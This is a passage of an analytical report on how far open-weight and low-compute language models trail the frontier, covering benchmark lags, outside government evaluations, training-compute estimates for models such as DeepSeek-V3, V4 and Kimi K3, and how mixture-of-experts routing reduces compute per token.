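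Epoch AI deals with this by randomly redrawing its benchmark scores many times and refitting the index each time. It treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long ago the best open model would have been level with the frontier by this rule, and the average was four months. The rule is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

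The same lag in months can also correspond to different gaps in points at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a four-month lag now means nearly twice the difference in ability that it did before.

### Votes and task length

On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes give each model a chess-style rating. Tunguz (2026) plotted the best open and closed ratings over time. Closed models led by a huge margin in 2023, were almost level with open ones for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, and pulled ahead again in 2026. The ratings are hard to saturate because a better answer is always possible. But few voters will check a proof or run a long program before voting, so the ratings are a weak guide to the abilities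 that worry regulators.

The research group METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It times paid programmers on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Lee, this was 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but this test is close to saturating too. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the test could set only a loose upper limit on its ability, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

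Task lengths convert to a lag through their doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that the best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, while the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such projections are unreliable. In June 2026, in a company blog post titled *Prediction*, Dborin extended a similar trend in the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin also applied the method to 18 separate benchmarks, where the gap had stayed at just under five months.

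### What outside testers found

Developers choose which scores to publish, so outside testing is most useful when it includes tests developers didn't choose or couldn't have seen. CAISI has tested Chinese models this way since 2025. Its first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

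Later that year CAISI (2025) ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 4.2×10^24 FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much. On a harder successor to MMLU, Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. Kimi did slightly better than GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament. Kimi solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

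CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro in April 2026 is the most useful for judging models near 10^25 FLOP, since V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7×10^24. It covered nine benchmarks, two of them held out, meaning that the questions are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles, and CAISI used a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. These are six of the nine results, in per cent:

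| Test | Access | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school competition mathematics) | public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | held out | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
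| ARC-AGI-2 | held out | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. It read the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report as putting V4-Pro level with models only two months old. DeepSeek had placed the model three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning. If frontier-competitive means within six months of the frontier, V4-Pro qualifies on DeepSeek's figures but not on CAISI's.

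CAISI tried to make the comparison fair. It ran V4-Pro on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, gave every model the same agent software and token budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to rule out a faulty set-up. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. Set-up details can affect scores. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics, which lowered scores by 5 to 10%.

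However, CAISI is not a neutral party. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because it is kept secret to prevent developers from tuning their models to it.

### Tuning to the test

A common objection to low-compute models is that they are good mainly at benchmarks. The test questions may have leaked into the training data (contamination). A developer may also train heavily on similar problems, or release whichever version scores highest. Any of these raises a model's score more than its ability.

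The held-out results give the objection some support. V4-Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private one. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

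Tuning is only one possible explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model from OpenAI, had almost the same pattern of scores as V4-Pro, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Either OpenAI tuned its model too, or cheaper models in general do relatively well on familiar kinds of problem and badly on long, unfamiliar ones. V4-Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that benchmark is public. The ranking of closed models also changes between tests. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench, so a single private test can have quirks of its own. It is safer to conclude that public scores overstate these open models' abilities than that their developers cheated.

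Defenders of open models cite usage as evidence of ability, because people would soon drop a model that was good only at tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that AI researchers he knew were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release. That is some evidence of real ability, but those researchers said they used it for its speed and simplicity, and a model can also be popular because it is cheap. Good performance doesn't guarantee users either. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, though Kimi scored higher on every one of CAISI's benchmarks.

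Performance on new problems is better evidence than usage. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. No developer could have trained on the answers. This shows that open models have real abilities, but they tend to trail the frontier by more on new tests than on familiar ones. On a test that Epoch AI built from 60 photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, they were about seven months behind.

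### Lags by domain

| What the test covers | Lag of leading open-weight models | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Overall, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Overall, CAISI's tests of V4-Pro | 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Overall, CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 | 6 months | July 2026 | CAISI |
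| Length of software tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The dates differ, and a single release can move any of these figures by months. Even so, the lag in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that compute limits are supposed to restrain, is about twice Raschka's overall figure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a somewhat shorter lag, putting GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models of most of 2025.

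A model far behind the frontier can still be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. But K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once given a way in, although their simulated network had no defenders.

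### Open-weight models and models under the line

Nearly all of these lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, but open-weight models only partly overlap with models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2 is open-weight and well under that threshold, while Llama 3.1-405B, which was 71 days behind the frontier at release by Raschka's measure, is open-weight and well over it. Some closed models are also under the threshold. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Yi-Large, a 2024 model from the Chinese company 01.AI, was trained with 1.8×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists no compute estimate for most recent closed models.

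The lag of open-weight models can therefore understate or overstate how far the best model trained with under 10^25 FLOP is behind the frontier. The three-month figure comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which probably took more than 10^25 FLOP if it builds on K3, as its name suggests. The best open model below that threshold would then be more than three months behind. But a closed developer may have a better model below the threshold without outsiders knowing how little compute it took.

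## Which models pass both tests

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case of a frontier-competitive model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Its training took about 3.4×10^24 FLOP, and it scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had led the field six months earlier. Several later models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have trailed the frontier by six months or less on some tests but by more on others. As of December 2026, no leading model is known to have used less than 10^25 FLOP.

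### The candidates

In the table below, "disclosed" means that the developer published both the active parameters and the number of tokens, which are enough to calculate the pretraining compute. The figures leave out post-training. The rivals' compute is much less certain. Their figures up to mid-2025 come from Epoch AI, and those for 2026 are guesses that Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of AI models, posted in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

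| Model | Released | Active / total parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Pretraining FLOP | Leading public rival | Rival's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | 72 / 72 | 18 | 7.9×10^24 (disclosed) | o1-preview | no estimate |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 70 / 70 | 15 | 6.3×10^24 (disclosed) | o1 | over 10^25 (guess) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37 / 671 | 14.8 | 3.3×10^24 (disclosed) | o1 | over 10^25 (guess) |
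| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 17 / 400 | 22 | 2.2×10^24 (disclosed) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | over 10^25 (guess) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 22 / 235 | 36 | 4.8×10^24 (disclosed) | o3 | over 10^25 (guess) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 / 1,040 | 15.5 | 3.0×10^24 (disclosed) | o3 | over 10^25 (guess) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 5 / 117 | not disclosed | 5×10^24 (estimated) | o3 | over 10^25 (guess) |
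| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 40 / 744 | 28.5 | 6.8×10^24 (disclosed) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 7×10^25 (guess) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 13 / 284 | 32 | 2.5×10^24 (disclosed) | GPT-5.5 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 49 / 1,600 | 33 | 9.7×10^24 (disclosed) | GPT-5.5 | no estimate |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 / 2,780 | not disclosed | probably over 10^25 (estimated) | Claude Fable 5 | over 10^26 (guess) |
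| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Oct 2026 | as K3 | as K3 | as K3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | over 10^26 (guess) |

The estimate of 5×10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is probably too high. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 hours for the run, which would be 7.5×10^24 FLOP even at the full 16-bit peak, so the model is below the 10^25 threshold. But the model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so 5×10^24 FLOP would correspond to about 160 trillion training tokens, more than four times as many as for any other model in the table. Either the chips ran well below the assumed speed or much of the time was spent on reinforcement learning.

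The table contains only open-weight models because their developers publish the numbers. Some closed models very likely belong in it too. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini reasoning models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train because they are small, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

### DeepSeek-V3 at its release

DeepSeek compared V3 with earlier and rival models on 22 benchmarks, limiting every answer to about 8,000 tokens. It also ran a test of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard, in which an OpenAI model judged the answers. These are nine of the results from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in per cent:

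| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 | 49.0 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
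| LiveCodeBench (short programs, reasoning allowed) | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 48.7 | 48.1 | 41.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 85.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 | 69.3 | 81.2 |

Across 22 benchmarks, V3 beat GPT-4o on 20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16 and Llama 3.1 405B on 21. It was far ahead in mathematics and short programming problems. It lost to Claude on graduate-level science and on fixing bugs in real software, a task closer to paid work than competition problems are. It was well behind GPT-4o on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts in English. DeepSeek attributes this to having devoted more of V3's training tokens to Chinese material, and V3 beat every rival on the Chinese version of the test.

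The comparison used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which was seven months old by then. The choice of version probably didn't matter much, since V3 also beat the November version on Epoch AI's index. The omission of o1 from DeepSeek's tables is more important, because o1 was well ahead of V3 on that index. DeepSeek claims the best mathematics results only among models that do not reason at length before answering.

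### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

The best evidence that V3 needed unusually little compute comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published the numbers. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

This is 11.5 times V3's pretraining compute. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters each used per token.

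DeepSeek also tested both models as they were before post-training. This is a fairer comparison than the one between the finished models, because V3's post-training used answers from one of DeepSeek's reasoning models and raised its scores in mathematics and programming. V3 scored 61.6% on a set of mathematics problems and Llama 49.0%. V3 also led by 65.2% to 54.9% on a basic programming test and by 87.1% to 84.4% on MMLU, and it was far ahead on Chinese exams. Llama did better on school reading comprehension, by 5 to 7 points, and slightly better on everyday physical reasoning and on one of two trivia tests.

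The comparison also included the loss itself, measured on the Pile, a public collection of text. DeepSeek reported it in bits per byte so that models that split text into different tokens could be compared. V3 scored 0.548 and Llama 0.542. Lower is better, so Llama was still ahead at predicting text, but only by about 1%.

The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much compute that 1% is worth. If the two models had differed only in compute, V3's loss should have been higher by a factor of 11.5^0.05, or 1.13. The actual factor was 1.011. Turning the formula round, a model of Llama's kind would have reached V3's loss with less compute than Llama by a factor of

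1.011^(1/0.05) = 1.011^20 ≈ 1.25

That comes to about 3×10^25 FLOP, nine times what DeepSeek used. The real advantage in plain prediction is probably smaller, because later scaling laws add a floor to the loss, so the last 1% takes more compute than Kaplan's formula implies. But V3 was well ahead on mathematics and programming, so the advantage there may have been larger than 11.5.

Some of V3's advantage also came from being released five months after Llama 3.1 405B. Ho and colleagues estimated progress at a factor of three a year, so five months account for a factor of about 1.6, which still leaves a factor of about seven. DeepSeek ran all these tests itself, but both models' weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

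### Qwen and Llama models under the line

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released three months before V3, was also trained with under 10^25 FLOP. It is a dense model, so sparsity is not the only way to stay below that threshold. Before post-training, it beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU (85.0% to 84.4%) and on mathematics (54.4% to 49.0%) with about a fifth of the compute. But its loss on the Pile was 0.638, 18% higher than Llama's, and it scored 71.9% on one trivia test against Llama's 82.7%. It seems to have been good at exams, mathematics and code without matching the larger model's general knowledge. The post-trained version was level with GPT-4o on graduate-level science but fixed fewer than half as many software bugs as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was close to the frontier in mathematics but not overall.

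Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in April 2025, is a stronger candidate. It can reason at length before answering, and Alibaba reported a score of 81.5% on the 2025 edition of AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1 and 86.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Aider, a test of editing existing programs, it scored 61.8% and Gemini scored 72.9%. By these figures, it had passed the December 2024 frontier within five months, using about an eighth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. However, the figures are Alibaba's own and come mostly from competition problems, where low-compute models tend to look strongest.

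Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, the same month as V3, and presented it as offering the quality of Llama 3.1 405B at a much lower running cost. On Meta's tests, it beat the larger model in mathematics (77.0% to 73.8%) and in following instructions, but scored lower on MMLU-Pro (68.9% to 73.3%). Its pretraining used a sixth as much compute. But Llama 3.1 405B was no longer at the frontier by then, so matching it did not make Llama 3.3 70B frontier-competitive.

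Llama 4 Maverick, a low-compute model released in April 2025, looked competitive at launch but not afterwards. Meta advertised a rating that put Maverick second on Chatbot Arena, but that rating was for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, whose weights differed from those people could download. When the site tested the public version, it ranked 32nd. Maverick also scored about 16% on Aider's harder, multi-language test, on which DeepSeek had reported 49.6% for V3. Meta denied having trained on test questions, and blamed some of the bad reports on early faults in how other companies ran the model. Even so, Maverick fell short of V3, which was four months older, although Meta had used a much larger unreleased model to train it.

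### Kimi K2, gpt-oss and GLM-5

Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out seven months after V3 and used slightly less pretraining compute. In Moonshot's comparison of models answering without lengthy reasoning, K2 matched Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science (75.1% to 74.9%) but fixed fewer of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified (65.8% to 72.5%). The reasoning models available at the time were far better at mathematics. Moonshot closed much of that gap in November 2025 with K2 Thinking, the version that CAISI found level with GPT-5 on two academic tests but well behind it at hacking.

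OpenAI said that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched its o4-mini on reasoning. It scored 80.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 83.3% for o3, which was then OpenAI's best model and less than four months old. But it answered only about 17% of SimpleQA questions correctly, fewer than V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss-120b.

When Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, it was the strongest model clearly under 10^25 FLOP. Z.ai reported that it fixed 77.8% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, about three percentage points fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. That public test probably overstates GLM-5's ability, since its successor, GLM-5.2, was much further behind on CAISI's private test.

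### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

V4-Flash, the smaller of two models DeepSeek released in April 2026, took 2.5×10^24 FLOP to pretrain, a quarter less than V3. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it beat V3.2 on most benchmarks even before post-training. With a large reasoning budget, it also approached the closed models of late 2025 on reasoning. However, it knew fewer facts than the larger V4-Pro and did worse on the hardest agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps.

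V4-Pro is a borderline case. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates from this that it trails the frontier by three to six months. DeepSeek also reports that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long documents but trailed it on knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal trials as a programming agent, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more weight because some of its tests were private, so V4-Pro may fail the capability test as well as the compute test.

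Kimi K3 was stronger than V4-Pro but was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In its July 2026 announcement, Moonshot ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that changes to the architecture, data and training had made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Even with that gain, a K3 trained on K2's pretraining compute would only have matched a K2-style model trained with about 7.5×10^24 FLOP, which would have been far behind the best models of mid-2026.

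Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was briefly almost level with the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its Artificial Analysis score at launch in October as 55, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further post-training. It therefore used more training compute than K3 and is no more likely to be under 10^25 FLOP.

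### How much more compute the rivals used

OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how much compute they used to train GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 is often said to have matched with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates 3.8×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6×10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 11.5 and 10.9 times V3's 3.3×10^24. It inferred both figures from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models with known training details had needed to score as well.

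This method is close to circular for judging efficiency. If OpenAI had found a way to train GPT-4o with very little compute, its high scores would still have produced a high estimate. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true compute of DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, and inferring it from scores. It got 4.6×10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0×10^24. For Qwen2.5-72B it got 1.5×10^25, nearly twice the true figure, which wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold. If the method overestimated GPT-4o's compute by the same factor as DeepSeek-V2's, the true figure would be about 8×10^24 FLOP. GPT-4o would then also be under the threshold, and would have used only 2.5 times as much compute as V3.

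The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost "a few $10M's to train". At MIRI's price of about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP, $20 million to $50 million would buy 2×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP, or 6 to 15 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. Only the ratio between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B is based on numbers published by both developers, and Llama was not the most efficient model of its day.

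The estimates for later models were even shakier, and in December 2026 Anthropic indicated that those for its own models had been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. He and his colleague Sam McCandlish also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports this in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capability more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. backslashN adds that, according to McCandlish, the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

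Anthropic didn't name the models or give a figure for any of them. Nesov's response shows how much the disclosure changed one careful outsider's view. He had thought that the models in the Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and had trained on 120 tokens for each of them:

6 × 650×10^9 × (120 × 650×10^9) ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP

He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

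6 × 450×10^9 × (60 × 450×10^9) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

This is a quarter of his earlier estimate. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26 FLOP and Opus 5.0 may have been too. He expects the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. These estimates are still guesswork, but he bases them on Anthropic's statement, prices and likely profit margins rather than inferring compute from test scores.

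On Nesov's old figure, Claude Opus 4.6 had 31 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and on the new one it had 7.5 times. Any Claude model under 10^26 FLOP used at most about nine times V4-Pro's compute, if V4-Pro's post-training took a tenth of its pretraining compute. For models where Anthropic used "much less", the ratio may be four or five. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5×10^26 FLOP, 50 times Kimi K2's pretraining compute. The disclosure doesn't cover Opus 4, which dates from 2025, but if that estimate was also too high by a factor of four, the ratio falls to about 12.

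These ratios also compare models of unequal ability, since V4-Pro was well behind Opus 4.6 on CAISI's harder tests. GPT-5 is a fairer match. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts it at about 6.7×10^25 FLOP, seven times V4-Pro's pretraining compute, but GPT-5 was eight months older. If ordinary progress makes training three times as efficient each year, eight months account for a factor of two, which leaves DeepSeek's methods three to four times as efficient as OpenAI's. This advantage is substantial, but far smaller than the factors of 30 or 50 that the older estimates implied.

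The disclosure is weak evidence about other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data. Some of them certainly used more compute. Epoch AI has fairly precise information on xAI's Grok-3, which took about 4.6×10^26 FLOP, 140 times as much as V3, and came out two months later. Grok-3 was the better model, but a developer's use of this much compute is not evidence that frontier performance requires it.

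### The leading models of December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the strongest public models at the start of December 2026. 机器之心 reports that they scored 179.4, 177.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, although Anthropic tested the Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's model with the public ones. Neither developer has said that any of the three was trained with under 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov estimates that both Claude models exceed it. McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic now supports, would probably bring more Claude models under regulation, so at least some Claude models must have been trained with more than that.

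The answer is clearer for the best open-weight models. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. K3 was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but GLM-5.3 may not have been. If it shares GLM-5's pretraining, as its name suggests, Z.ai could have trained it on another 13 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP.

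DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is an even better candidate. Franzen lists its October 2026 version and GPT-6 Astra among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook on the Artificial Analysis index. If V4.1-Flash has the same 13 billion active parameters as V4-Flash and builds on its pretraining, it could have trained on a further 96 trillion tokens, three times V4-Flash's original amount, without exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

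## Using sparsity to spend less compute per token

Almost every low-compute model that has come close to the frontier since DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Using only a few experts for each token reduces arithmetic but requires more memory and more traffic between chips. The extra parameters also seem to improve factual recall more than reasoning.

### One token through an expert layer

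A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (V3 has 61). Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

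By this point the token is a list of numbers, u, with 7,168 entries in V3. The router has a list of the same length for each expert, eᵢ, which it learns in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the steps:

1. Multiply u and eᵢ entry by entry, add up the products, and squeeze the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The result, sᵢ, is the token's affinity for expert i.
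2. Keep the K experts with the highest affinities.
3. Divide each of their affinities by the total for all K, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. Run the token through those K experts and through a shared expert, which processes every token. Add the weighted outputs and the shared expert's output to u.

In symbols, with Eᵢ for the chosen experts and E₀ for the shared one:

output = u + E₀(u) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u)

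Take a toy layer with four experts and K = 2, and a token with only two entries, u = (1, 2):

| Expert | eᵢ | Sum of products | Affinity sᵢ | Weight gᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | not chosen |
| C | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.27 | not chosen |
| D | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

If A produces (0.4, 0), D produces (0, 1) and the shared expert produces (0.1, 0.1), the output is

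(1, 2) + (0.1, 0.1) + 0.55 × (0.4, 0) + 0.45 × (0, 1) = (1.32, 2.55)

Experts B and C do no arithmetic for this token, though the next token may go to them. Developers don't assign subjects to the experts, so any specialisation comes from training. DeepSeek saw such specialisation in two small test models, where the load on individual experts changed with the kind of text.

### How 671 billion parameters become 37 billion

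V3's first three layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts, of which a token uses eight, and one shared expert. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With the dimensions that DeepSeek published, the whole model adds up as follows, in billions of parameters:

| Part of V3 | Total | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
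| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Dense layers, vocabulary tables and routers | about 3 | about 2 |
| Whole model | 671 | 37 |

The experts hold 98% of the parameters, and a token uses only nine of the 257 in each layer.

Sparsity saves compute because most of what a model has learned is irrelevant to any one token. Predicting the next word of a recipe doesn't require knowledge of French tax law, but a dense model still runs the parameters that store it. In a sparse model, the total number of parameters limits how much the model can store, while the number active for each token determines how much compute that token takes.

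A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6.0×10^25 FLOP to train on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, 18 times as much as V3 and six times the 10^25 limit. On DeepSeek's cluster, at the same speed, the run would have taken 2.7 years instead of 54 days. But the dense model would have been better than V3, because it would have used 18 times as much compute on each token. Sparsity therefore reduces the compute needed to reach a given quality by less than a factor of 18. To measure the reduction, researchers have to compare sparse and dense models, or more and less sparse ones, at equal quality.

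### What the scaling studies found

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models of many sizes on several compute budgets and fitted a surface to their losses. They measured sparsity, S, as the share of experts that a token does not use. V3 uses eight of 256 experts per token, which gives S = 0.97, and their tests included models at 0.98. At every budget, the loss kept falling as S rose, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for training on more tokens.

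The result changes when memory limits the total number of parameters. Raising S then reduces the active parameters without adding stored ones, and beyond some point the loss gets worse. The best S was higher for larger models and lower for larger compute budgets. The opposite claim about budgets in the paper's closing discussion conflicts with its finding that too much sparsity hurts a model that is small for its budget. A very sparse model therefore suits a developer short of chips but not of memory, while a less sparse one suits a developer with plenty of compute but a fixed memory limit.

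Abnar and colleagues added sparsity to the usual scaling law:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms and the floor e also appear in scaling laws for dense models. The third term depends only on sparsity, and it shrinks as the model becomes sparser because its fitted exponent λ is negative. The fourth links sparsity to size, since (1−S) × N is roughly the number of active parameters. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same equation to a new set of training runs, with a slightly different definition of sparsity. At all five budgets, more sparsity again meant a lower loss, more total parameters and fewer active ones.

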